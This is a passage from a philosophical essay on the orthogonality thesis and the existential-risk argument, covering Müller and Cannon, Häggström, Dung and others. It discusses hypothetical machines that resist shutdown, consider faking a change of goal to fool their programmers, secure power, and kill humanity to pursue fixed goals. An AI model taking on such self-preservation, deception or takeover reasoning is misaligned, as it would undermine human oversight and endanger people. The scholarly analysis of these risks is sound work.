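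Even the strong version fails only if "compatible" means that the intelligence and the goal would last together. Just before it adds the penalty, the clever machine is a highly intelligent agent whose only goal is clips. The example therefore assumes the kind of agent that Bostrom claimed is possible in principle. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their cases could equally count against goal-content integrity, but they present them as a challenge to orthogonality because the decision to change the goal usually depends on the machine's intelligence. Goal-content integrity seems the more natural target, since the cases concern what an agent does with a goal it already has.

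The title changed to reflect the narrower claim. The January 2020 preprint was titled *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, although it already distinguished the two versions of the thesis. A referee worried that people would cite the paper as evidence against the dangers of AI, and asked for a more careful title and abstract. The version published in *Philosophies* that December has "Strong" in its title, and its abstract ends with a statement that the analysis does not weaken arguments about the risks of AGI.

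A smaller revision made the paper less clear. In the preprint, the "full" thesis applies to a dominant machine, but in the published version, the "weak" thesis does. The weak thesis isn't about any particular environment. The earlier wording fits the argument better because a dominant machine doesn't need to impress anyone, so it can combine great intelligence with almost any goal and keep both.

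### How much comfort this offers

That concession matters because people have most reason to fear a machine with no rivals. If it becomes dominant before anyone can inspect its goal or bargain with it, it has no game-theoretic reason to change that goal.

The paper opens with a more hopeful story. A paperclip machine of roughly human intelligence alarms its programmers, who might switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, realises that they won't believe it, and so rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. Later it includes the wishes of the rest of humanity. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

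This would be safer than purely strategic cooperation, which Bostrom warned could take "a sinister turn" once the machine no longer gained from it. But the story only works if the programmers can tell a real change from a fake one while they can still switch the machine off. The machine considers pretending, and decides against it only because it would probably get caught. Afterwards, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a virus to restore the old goal.

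A real change of goal might not be permanent either. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by adopting a shared goal that values both products equally. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer has approved each step and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

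The machine could have protected itself by adding a rule, at the first step, against any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. But that rule would make it a less trustworthy ally, because its partner would know that the old goal still limited how it could change. People bargaining with such a machine would have the same problem. They would want its new concern for them to survive every later bargain, including those it made with agents far more powerful than them.

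## Whether the argument for existential risk uses two notions of intelligence

Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and Miller and colleagues asked what a machine with a great deal of that skill would do among other agents. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, doubt that this skill alone could make a machine a threat to all of humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that people who warn of such a threat use one notion of intelligence to show that a machine could escape human control and another to show that it could have any goal.

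### One word in two premises

They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim, after the popular name for the moment when machines become superintelligent. It goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

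Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, provided each uses "intelligence" in its own sense. They say that in the singularity claim we imagine an agent like us with more of what we have. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence fits this, since it mentions virtually all domains of interest. They call intelligence in this sense general intelligence and take it to include the ability to step back from a task and reflect on goals.

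The orthogonality thesis uses Bostrom's narrower sense of intelligence, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. It resembles a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent's goals come from outside and stay the same however good it gets at achieving them. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who noticed that formal decision theory doesn't stop an agent from changing its utilities without changing its probabilities, a possibility hardly anyone had considered.

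With *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, the argument becomes:

1. Superintelligent (*g*) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (*i*) can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent (*g*, *i*) AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

If the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, it is invalid, because its premises are not about the same thing. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. For example, if a heron is standing on a bank, and banks lend money, it doesn't follow that the heron is standing on something that lends money.

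One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so if the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, it should also be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold only for a part of the machine's mind. The machine's planning skill may be able to serve any goal, but another part of its mind may still rule some goals out.

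Müller and Cannon are right that the two definitions of intelligence differ and that Bostrom uses both. The argument for existential risk fails only if no single definition makes both premises true, so they test the premises under each definition in turn.

### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis looks false if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. People reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and we hold people responsible for what they do partly because they can respond to moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and stop. A machine that far exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

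A defender of the thesis would have to say one of four things about such a machine: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but wouldn't, that it would reflect on them but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström replied within months and took the four suggestions one at a time. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since ethical reasoning is one of the domains of interest and a machine that was bad at it wouldn't count as superintelligent. He rejects the idea that a machine might revise its goal and not act on the new one. He says that in AI a machine's goal is whatever it acts towards, so a machine that still worked for its old goal would not have revised it.

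He is less sure whether the machine would choose to reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since it achieves its final goal by picking good ones. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and he suggests, "extrapolating wildly", that a superintelligence might do so even more. But he thinks this could depend on how its designers build it.

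He relies mostly on the remaining suggestion, that the machine would reflect on its goals but not revise them. His reason is goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to. He therefore expects the machine to revise its goals rarely or never, except in special situations such as an ultimatum from a stronger machine.

Dung gives much the same answer: a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, but might have no motive to change it. In a summary of his article, Dung compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason not to change it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* doesn't undermine this prediction, because it concerns what rationality requires rather than what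 such an agent would choose.

People sometimes revise their goals, but this is also weaker evidence than Müller and Cannon need. It shows only that a generally intelligent agent can revise a goal, not that all or nearly all such agents would give up a harmful one. An agent may never use the ability, just as most adults could learn Finnish but never will. An agent may also reflect on a goal and keep it. A mother can think honestly for a week about whether her child deserves so much of her life and remain exactly as devoted as before.

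Müller and Cannon can fairly reply that they were asking for an argument. Bostrom's remark that a search for the best plan can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, and they say that extending the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence would need substantial new arguments. Häggström supplies one, but it assumes that the machine judges everything by a single standard. A person wondering whether to give up her career can judge it by its effect on her friendships, and judge the friendships by their effect on her work. A machine built like a person, with several competing goals, could do the same, so Häggström's argument is much less convincing for such a machine than for one built like the paperclip maximizer.

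### "Then that was never its goal"

In the same exchange as the ultimatum example, Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't look past its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would contradict the assumption of the thought experiment. Its real goal would have been to make as many paperclips as possible until it found a goal that was worthier by some more fundamental measure, and then to pursue that goal.

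Whether this explains anything depends on what is inside the machine. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees until midnight and then lets it cool to 16. Someone opens the case and finds a timer. It makes sense to say the thermostat was set all along to "20 until midnight, then 16", and anyone who knows this can predict what it will do tomorrow. Now suppose there was no timer, and lightning changed the setting. We could still say it was set to "20 until lightning strikes, then 16", but that would explain nothing, because we could add such a clause after any event.

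The same goes for Häggström's longer goal. If the machine already had a part that compared goals by their worth, the longer description is accurate, and an engineer could have discovered this beforehand. If it had no such part and lost interest in paperclips after reading about coral reefs, it would be more natural to say that its goal had changed.

Häggström's definition of a final goal can't protect the orthogonality thesis either. If every machine above a certain level of intelligence gave up paperclips for ecosystems, then by his definition none of them ever had paperclips as its final goal. But then no machine that intelligent could have that final goal, which is what an opponent of the thesis believes. The definition guarantees that a machine won't abandon a final goal because it finds a worthier one, but leaves open which final goals a highly intelligent machine can have.

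Häggström admits that his reply has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he was defending. The reply shows only that if a machine judges every option by how many paperclips would result, arguments about the value of ecosystems will not persuade it to stop making them. Armstrong's designs for capable agents with arbitrary goals were meant to address whether people could build such a machine.

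### Stepping out of the frame

Müller and Cannon next read both premises as being about instrumental intelligence. The orthogonality thesis raises no problem on this reading, but they doubt that a merely instrumental machine could threaten humanity. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games far better than any person, and nobody thinks they threaten humanity. A chess program chooses excellent moves but has no information about what the pieces look like or about the world outside the board.

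A system's "frame", as they use the word, is the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. The word comes from the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify what is relevant in a given situation. A human chess player can step outside the frame of the board. Playing against a small child, she may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

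In stories about dangerous machines, the machine also reasons beyond its original task. Omohundro described a computer with the goal of maximizing its chess performance. It works out that it needs more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival, and it might conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is dangerous only because it thinks about more than chess moves. They believe it is using something like general intelligence, and they ask why an intelligence that broad should be unable to reflect on its goals.

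They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The foot soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. He has to think about many things, including how to stay alive, but his problem stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because different things matter as the battle changes. She may realise that she should withdraw and lose this battle to win the war.

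But the general doesn't reconsider her final goal. She withdraws because she still wants to win the war. Her thinking is broader and more flexible than the soldier's, but it is all about means. To do what Müller and Cannon have in mind, she would have to ask whether her side ought to be fighting at all, and many able generals have changed their plans often without asking that.

"Stepping out of the frame" covers both the ability to notice that something unexpected, such as the electricity supply, bears on the goal and the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Omohundro's computer needs only the first. Müller and Cannon object that it would be arbitrary for the machine's realisations to stop just before it saw the relevance of reflecting on goals. But whether something is relevant depends on the goal. Electricity is relevant to winning at chess because a computer without power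 can't play. Whether chess matters has no bearing on who wins, so a machine whose only goal is to win has no reason to consider that question, even though it has a reason to think about power stations.

Their objection would be stronger against a machine that didn't judge the relevance of everything by one standard. It is an open question whether engineers could make a mind that understands almost everything but still judges relevance only by what matters to chess. The answer depends on how such minds work, not on the meaning of the word "intelligence".

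### What a Go machine could think

To show how odd the standard picture is, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program that maximizes its expected utility. They list fourteen thoughts and say that, according to the standard picture, the machine could have the first four but not the other ten. The first four include robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. The other ten include the thoughts that it is responsible for its actions and that winning by better play would be more honourable than winning by bribery.

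Häggström finds the word "accessible" ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider them and a superintelligence can do anything that people can do with their minds. Present-day chatbots can already write a decent essay in favour of any of them.

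Strong accessibility is different, and he illustrates this with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less likely to reach this conclusion, because it is false. Similarly, he says, the Go machine may fail to conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, because it is too intelligent to believe something false. He takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins at Go. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, killing everyone has zero utility for this machine.

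This seems to misread the sentence. Müller and Cannon's list also contains the thought that maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility, so they evidently mean good or bad for everyone, and a machine that knew English would notice this. A doctor's statement that a drug is bad for the liver is true even if the patient doesn't care about his liver. The Go machine could likewise agree that killing everyone would be terrible for them and still continue with its plan.

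A better reply is therefore to let the machine have all fourteen thoughts and ask what they would do to its plans. Here are some of them, on the assumption that winning at Go is the only thing it wants:

| Thought | On the standard picture, according to Müller and Cannon | Likely effect on the machine's plan |
|---|---|---|
| It can't win if someone turns it off | Accessible | It protects its power supply |
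| Killing all humans would improve its chances | Accessible | It looks for a way to do so |
| World domination may cause suffering and violate rights | Not accessible | It expects resistance and prepares for it |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it | Not accessible | It keeps promises when a good reputation helps it win |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Not accessible | It removes conflicts among its subgoals |
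| Some things matter more than its winning at Go | Not accessible | None |

The machine can use several of the thoughts it was supposedly unable to have, but they don't make it safer, because it uses them all to win. Müller and Cannon say that the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung objects that they misconstrue the thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning.

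Müller and Cannon also make a concession that weakens their conclusion. They allow that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, from the strictly instrumental, through some that permit a limited widening of the frame, to completely unrestricted reflection, and that designers might find a "middle way". Someone who fears AI needs only one point on that continuum where a machine can think about electricity, money and human psychology without giving up its goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that no notion of intelligence could support both premises of the argument, but they haven't examined the middle of the continuum closely enough to show this.

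### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

Häggström also makes the bolder claim that it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. In his examples, everything the paperclip maximizer does serves the goal of making paperclips, including the reasoning that leads it to accept the stronger machine's ultimatum. If all intelligence is instrumental, both premises would use the same notion of intelligence, and the charge of equivocation would fail.

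Any mental ability can plausibly serve a goal, but it may also change that goal. Reading helps a lawyer win cases, and she may also read a novel that makes her want to leave the law. So the fact that reflection is useful doesn't show that a machine could reflect without limit and keep its original goal.

Häggström also suggests that our readiness to reconsider our goals, which Müller and Cannon see as part of our intelligence, is a symptom of confusion. On his account, people have poor insight into what they ultimately want, so they try one aim after another until something feels right, and they are easily swayed by those around them. The machine has no such confusion about its goal, and he thinks one of its closest human equivalents is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next shot.

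The comparison usefully shows how someone can plan well for an end that almost everybody would reject. It is doubtful as an account of ordinary people, who can be confused about their final goals only if they have them. Häggström concedes that whether they do is debatable. A young man who has no fixed final goal and is working out what to live for isn't failing to see something that a better-informed machine would see at once.

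In a talk the following January, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) described general intelligence as "problem-solving" and "problem-defining". He suggested that humans owe much of their success to "normative metacognition", the ability to reflect on their own goals, which he says is also called ethics. He also distinguished real goals from as-if goals. A real goal has subjective value for the agent, who aims for it and is aware of it. A chess computer has only an as-if goal, which is a target somebody else has set.

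That distinction may matter for many purposes, but a machine with only as-if goals can still be dangerous, as a heat-seeking missile is. A machine with no real goals would also have nothing to reflect on in Müller's sense, so there would be less reason to expect reflection to make it safe.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related point that researchers could count the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and it imagines machines that can dissent from the goals people assign them. Engineers might have good reasons to try to build such machines, but redefining "intelligence" wouldn't change which machines they actually build. If we called a machine intelligent only when it judged goals well, people who worry about extinction would still have to worry about very powerful machines that didn't meet the definition.

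### The relativist repair

Müller and Cannon look for an extra assumption that might rescue the original argument. One candidate is relativism about goals, the view that no goal is really better than any other. An agent could have a utility function that favors maximizing pain or minimizing it, keeping promises or breaking them. Comparing two such functions would require a third as a standard, which would be no better founded than the others. People who believe they are reflecting on their ultimate goals would then be mistaken, since there would be nothing to find out.

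This would make the orthogonality thesis true even of general intelligence. A machine could exceed us in every domain and still not discover that its goal was bad, because no such discovery would be possible. Both premises could then use the general notion of intelligence, and the argument would be valid.

Müller and Cannon object to what relativism would imply. A relativist who warns of existential risk can only mean that extinction is bad by her own standards. By someone else's standards it may be good, and the two couldn't discuss who was right. If the argument for existential risk depends on such a view, its defenders should say so and justify it, and Müller and Cannon find that nobody has. They add that human extinction might conceivably be the best outcome ethically and that some arguments support this, though they don't wish to advocate it. A superintelligence might conclude this too.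 But if its intelligence made it more likely than other agents to do so, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and it would be strange to keep calling extinction a "risk".

A defender of the thesis doesn't have to accept relativism. Even if some goals really are better than others, a machine might know which ones are better and not care. Relativism wouldn't make all reflection pointless either, because an agent could still discover that two of its goals conflict and that it has to give one of them up. And people can call something a risk simply because they want to avoid it. For example, a patient who thinks all values are subjective can still discuss her tumour with a surgeon. Häggström, who is very sceptical about objective moral truths but argues about ethics almost daily, calls Müller and Cannon's portrait of the relativist a straw man.

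The other repair they consider is that a machine might have moral insight without any motivation to act on it. They say this assumption would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary to the argument and would itself need a substantial defence.

### What the risk argument needs

The argument Müller and Cannon reconstruct lacks a premise even if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. If a superintelligence can have any goal, it can have a harmless one, so the conclusion about risk also requires the premise that a harmful goal is reasonably likely.

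In symbols, with the exceptions left out, the orthogonality thesis says:

∀L ∀G ◇∃x (x has intelligence L and final goal G)

For every level of intelligence L and every goal G, it is possible (◇) for some agent to have both. The argument for risk needs something quite different:

Risk = P(C) × P(H | C)

Here C means that people build a machine capable enough to escape their control, and H means that it has a goal whose pursuit would destroy humanity and keeps that goal until it has acted on it. If someone puts P(C) at one half and P(H | C) at one tenth, the risk is 5%. The formula doesn't mention intelligence, so it can't use the word in two senses. It also doesn't require every goal to be possible at every level of intelligence. Even if paperclips, sand and the digits of pi all turned out to be impossible goals for a superintelligence, one possible goal that was dangerous would be enough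 to create a risk.

Several authors give the thesis this more modest role, as Armstrong did when he treated it mainly as a warning to designers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that a system's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. Dung notes that the thesis may be logically stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the risk argument uses only this weaker claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a scenario in which designers misspecify the objective, the machine pursues self-preservation as a means, and its abilities may quickly surpass ours, which doesn't require that every goal be possible for a machine.

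On this reading, the objection from reflection becomes a reason to lower P(H | C). It may be a good reason, since machines that understand the world well may tend to give up destructive goals. But the tendency would have to be very strong, especially if there were many machines. If there were twenty, and each independently had a 90% chance of reasoning its way to a harmless goal, the chance that all twenty would do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chances might not be independent, since copies of one design would probably succeed or fail together. The well-behaved machines might also be able to stop the others. Häggström also stresses that the conclusion is about a probability. His own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is close to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested.

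Reflection would also have to come in time to prevent the harm. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 260 BCE. According to his inscriptions, a hundred thousand people died, and he then felt deep remorse and gave up wars of conquest. He reflected on his goal and changed it, but only after those people had died.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey in *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini answer Müller and Cannon partly by suggesting the word "supercapability" for being very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. They say a machine could gain power this way without a unified general intelligence, consciousness or humanlike desires. Machines could also gain power, they say, if people made enough copies of moderately capable systems, or handed over power voluntarily, for instance by letting AI control military drones.

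Müller and Cannon accept part of this. They write that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk. They deny that it would be the superintelligence risk Bostrom described. Their denial depends on the claim that an instrumental machine can't range widely enough without starting to question its goals, and the example of the general doesn't support that claim. They also say that they could be wrong and that the stakes make the subject worth investigating.

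Bales and colleagues also appeal to history. Human beings have general intelligence, and some have threatened huge numbers of people without going through any transformative self-examination. They ask why this combination should be unlikely in machines if it is common in humans.

Dung mentions some historical evidence on the other side. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, which would suggest some connection between intellect and moral insight. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual insight to oppose Hitler. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic supporters of the Nazis. Even a real correlation would have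 exceptions, and even one exception among machines of this kind could be too many.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Müller and Cannon in criticizing the thesis. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things the two develop together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This makes it reasonable to doubt that anyone will ever meet a pure paperclip maximizer. It is less reassuring about danger in general, because an agent whose intelligence and values developed together can still have values that conflict with the interests of others, as a wolf's do with a sheep's.

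Bales and colleagues draw a more practical lesson from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who noted that safety will depend on the particular goals that future systems develop. Human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all constrain those goals. The important question is whether high intelligence is compatible with those particular goals, but both sides have spent much of their effort on goals in general.

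Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, sketches how orthogonality might partly fail. He pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If every superintelligence converges on a single moral truth, there is only one resting place. But there could also be a moderate number of resting places, with the machine's starting goal determining which one it reaches. Reflection would then change a machine's goal but could still leave it with a terrible one. Designers would have to find out which resting places were safe for people and make sure that the machine started with a goal that led to one of them.

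## Whether moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence

If every superintelligence ended up with the same moral goal, something would have to cause this. The cause might be the moral truth itself, since a machine clever enough to discover that killing people is wrong might refrain from killing them for that reason.

Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examined this possibility and three other challenges to the orthogonality thesis and the related instrumental convergence thesis. He judged the challenges "far from conclusive", but thought they gave reason to be cautious about predicting what a superintelligence would want. He returned to the moral challenge in his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon.

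### The Moral Realism Tall Order

In 2021 Häggström began with the Go machine and the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". We could give the sentence a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's own goal. It could mean that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, or that it would leave less pleasure in the world after subtracting suffering. The machine could work out that both statements are true and still go ahead with the killing, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey commandments or increase pleasure.

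So the machine needs more than facts of this sort. The hope is that one morality is objectively true, and that knowing it would change what the machine does:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which claims these are (knowability).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of motivational internalism).
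4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine will act morally, whatever goal it started with.

Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He calls knowability "moral cognitivism", a term philosophers more often use for the view that moral judgements express beliefs. His internalism is also stronger than the ordinary kind, which guarantees only some motivation and so allows the agent to act otherwise.

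Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case against Müller and Cannon. A paperclip maximizer would stop judging new goals by how many clips they led to and adopt whatever goal morality required. He remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that anything intelligent enough tried to do good.

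The argument also depends on the machine looking for the moral truth, which it might not do even if it were able to learn it. To deal with people, a Go machine needs to know only what they believe about right and wrong, not whether those beliefs are true.

### Which premise the defenders reject

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis resist the argument at different points. Häggström doubts moral realism but still thinks ethics matters. He cites the expressivist philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe a special kind of fact. Blackburn says he is as certain as any realist that stamping on babies is wrong. If Blackburn is right about moral judgements, a machine could know every fact and still not care about babies, because there would be no further moral fact for it to discover.

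Armstrong leaves realism aside and observes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion just because people will die. He asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. He hopes studying the goals of increasingly capable systems will help show which kinds of agents the realist's arguments could influence.

Bostrom can grant moral realism and still question the other two premises. In his replies to the objection about motivating beliefs, he says a superintelligence might never grasp the moral facts, or might have a desire that outweighs any motivation to act on them.

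It is easier to accept that moral truths can be known if ethics resembles mathematics. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who all prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are real as mathematical ones are, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and machines will come to agree about values. She doesn't claim more than this, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

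Someone who dislikes a mathematical theorem can check its proof line by line and find that she has to accept it. Nobody has a comparable way of checking whether it is wrong to break a promise in order to help a person in need, one of Sekatskaya's examples of a disputed question. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about such cases. A more intelligent mind might settle them, or might only find better arguments for each side.

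Knowing a truth doesn't make anyone do anything, even in mathematics. Sekatskaya similarly argues that an agent can break a moral law it recognises, whereas nobody can break a physical law, and that we blame people only because they can break moral laws. On her view, an agent free enough to deserve praise for behaving well must also be able to behave badly. This counts against Häggström's demanding internalism, on which knowledge of morality compels the machine to follow it.

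### What a survey of philosophers can tell us

Dung (2024) takes the argument seriously partly because its premises are fairly popular. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for the views of people who specialise in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Opposite view | Other |
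|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

Each row adds up to a little over 100%, probably because some people gave more than one answer. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

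If the same people answered both questions, the two main figures show only that between 6.5% and 41.2% of metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. Multiplying the figures gives about 27% (0.6535 × 0.4118), which is correct only if realists are just as likely as everyone else to be internalists.

Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share who accept both realism and internalism is probably below 27%. For example, if 30% of realists were internalists, the share would be 0.6535 × 0.30, or about 20%.

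There is a good reason for the two views to pull apart. Three attractive claims about morality seem not to fit together:

- Moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts.
- Moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them.
- Beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire.

Anyone who accepts Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire has to give up either the claim that moral judgments describe objective facts or the claim that they motivate whoever makes them. Expressivists give up the first, because they take moral judgments to express attitudes, which unsurprisingly motivate the people who have them. Many realists give up the second. The argument that moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence depends on both claims, so its supporters have to reject Hume's view.

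In any case, the percentage of experts who accept a view isn't the probability that it is true. In *Moral realism and AI alignment*, Oesterheld (2018) suggested a way to make progress that doesn't depend on expert opinion. He sorted versions of realism by what they imply about AI, and argued that designing AI along the lines realists favour would bypass the philosophical dispute while helping to resolve disagreements that aren't philosophical. He concluded that even people who reject realism should want realists to pursue this work. One of the non-philosophical disagreements might be whether machines built in very different ways would come to the same moral conclusions. If they did, the reason might be that they had found the truth or just that they had learned from the same human books.

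### Motivation that depends on something else, or is too weak

Many internalists hold a weaker view than the argument requires, called conditional internalism. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it if she meets some further condition. Some philosophers say that she must be psychologically normal, and others that she must be practically rational.

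The view that moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people allows for familiar cases in which a judgement fails to motivate. A woman with severe depression may sincerely believe that she ought to ring her brother on his birthday and feel no inclination to do so. Her case is consistent with the view because her illness explains why the judgement doesn't move her.

Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the condition. This is easy to accept if the condition is psychological normality, which presumably means being normal for a human, but less obvious if it is practical rationality. If practical rationality is only skill in choosing means to ends, a superintelligence would have plenty of it, so any moral judgement it made would motivate it. Dung's account of what counts as a moral judgement gives him a reply to this possibility. If practical rationality includes responding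 properly to moral reasons, a superintelligence might not be practically rational, but opponents will ask how anything so intelligent could fail to be. That question leads to Kant's claim that moral requirements come from reason itself.

Dung also notes that many internalists think other motives can defeat the motivation a moral judgement brings. An adult's body contains around four grams of iron, which is enough for about four paperclips. Suppose a machine has come to believe that killing is wrong, and scores its plans like this:

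Score = clips made − *w* × people killed

Ordinary internalism implies only that *w* is greater than zero. If *w* is 1, the machine gains three points by killing someone for the iron. If *w* is a million, it won't kill anyone for the iron, but it will still destroy a town and kill its 10,000 people to build a factory that makes 20 billion clips. It loses 10 billion points for the deaths and gains 20 billion for the clips.

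If moral beliefs motivate as strongly as Danaher thought they should, *w* would be large. But a machine that can make an enormous number of paperclips would be safe for people only if it put morality first however many paperclips were at stake. Few people are motivated like that, even among those whose moral judgements are clearly sincere.

In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, Corabi (2017) argued that a superintelligence's motivation would probably be more complicated than most theorists had supposed. He thought conflicts among the goals it might adopt could realistically leave it unable to act.

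That could happen if the machine couldn't compare one goal with another. A machine with a formula like the one above wouldn't get stuck, because the formula gives an answer in every case. People with conflicting goals seldom stop acting altogether either, and usually follow whichever motive is stronger that day. A company that built a paralysed machine would also have a strong commercial reason to repair it, perhaps by removing the moral scruples that paralysed it.

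### The professor who doesn't care

Dung grants even the strong version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, and argues that a superintelligence could still behave terribly.

Dung relies on amoralists, the standard problem case for internalism. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of ethics who has written an excellent textbook on our duties to strangers and gives wise advice to a hospital. When she finds a man collapsed on her doorstep, she remarks that one ought to help him, but she feels no inclination to help and steps over him. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists.

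Externalists, who think that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, say that the professor knows she ought to help and doesn't care. Strong internalists can't say this. Most of them allow that people like her could exist, but deny that she is really making a moral judgement when she says that one ought to help.

Internalists have explained this in several ways. R. M. Hare suggested in 1963 that such people use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, so the professor means only that other people call helping obligatory. Others say that someone who is never moved by moral words isn't fully competent with them, but on either account the professor still doesn't help the man on the doorstep.

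Dung concludes that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what anyone will do. If a club counts people as members only once they have paid, then all its members have paid, but the rule doesn't cause anyone to pay. Strong internalism implies that a machine which says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips hasn't made a sincere moral judgement. It doesn't rule out such a machine, and Dung writes that this is "not comforting".

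If being motivated is part of making a moral judgement, the original argument's premise about knowledge assumes its conclusion. Its supporters want to show first that a superintelligence would know what is right, and then that this knowledge would motivate it. But they would have to establish that it has moral motivation before they could establish that it has moral knowledge.

Another view, also called internalism, holds that a vivid understanding of another person's suffering will in fact produce a wish to relieve it. Dung's reply doesn't apply to this view, because the view is a claim about how minds work. Torturers are a problem for it, since they need a good understanding of what hurts. Someone could say that torturers don't understand suffering vividly enough, but without an independent way to measure vividness, that would just be another definition.

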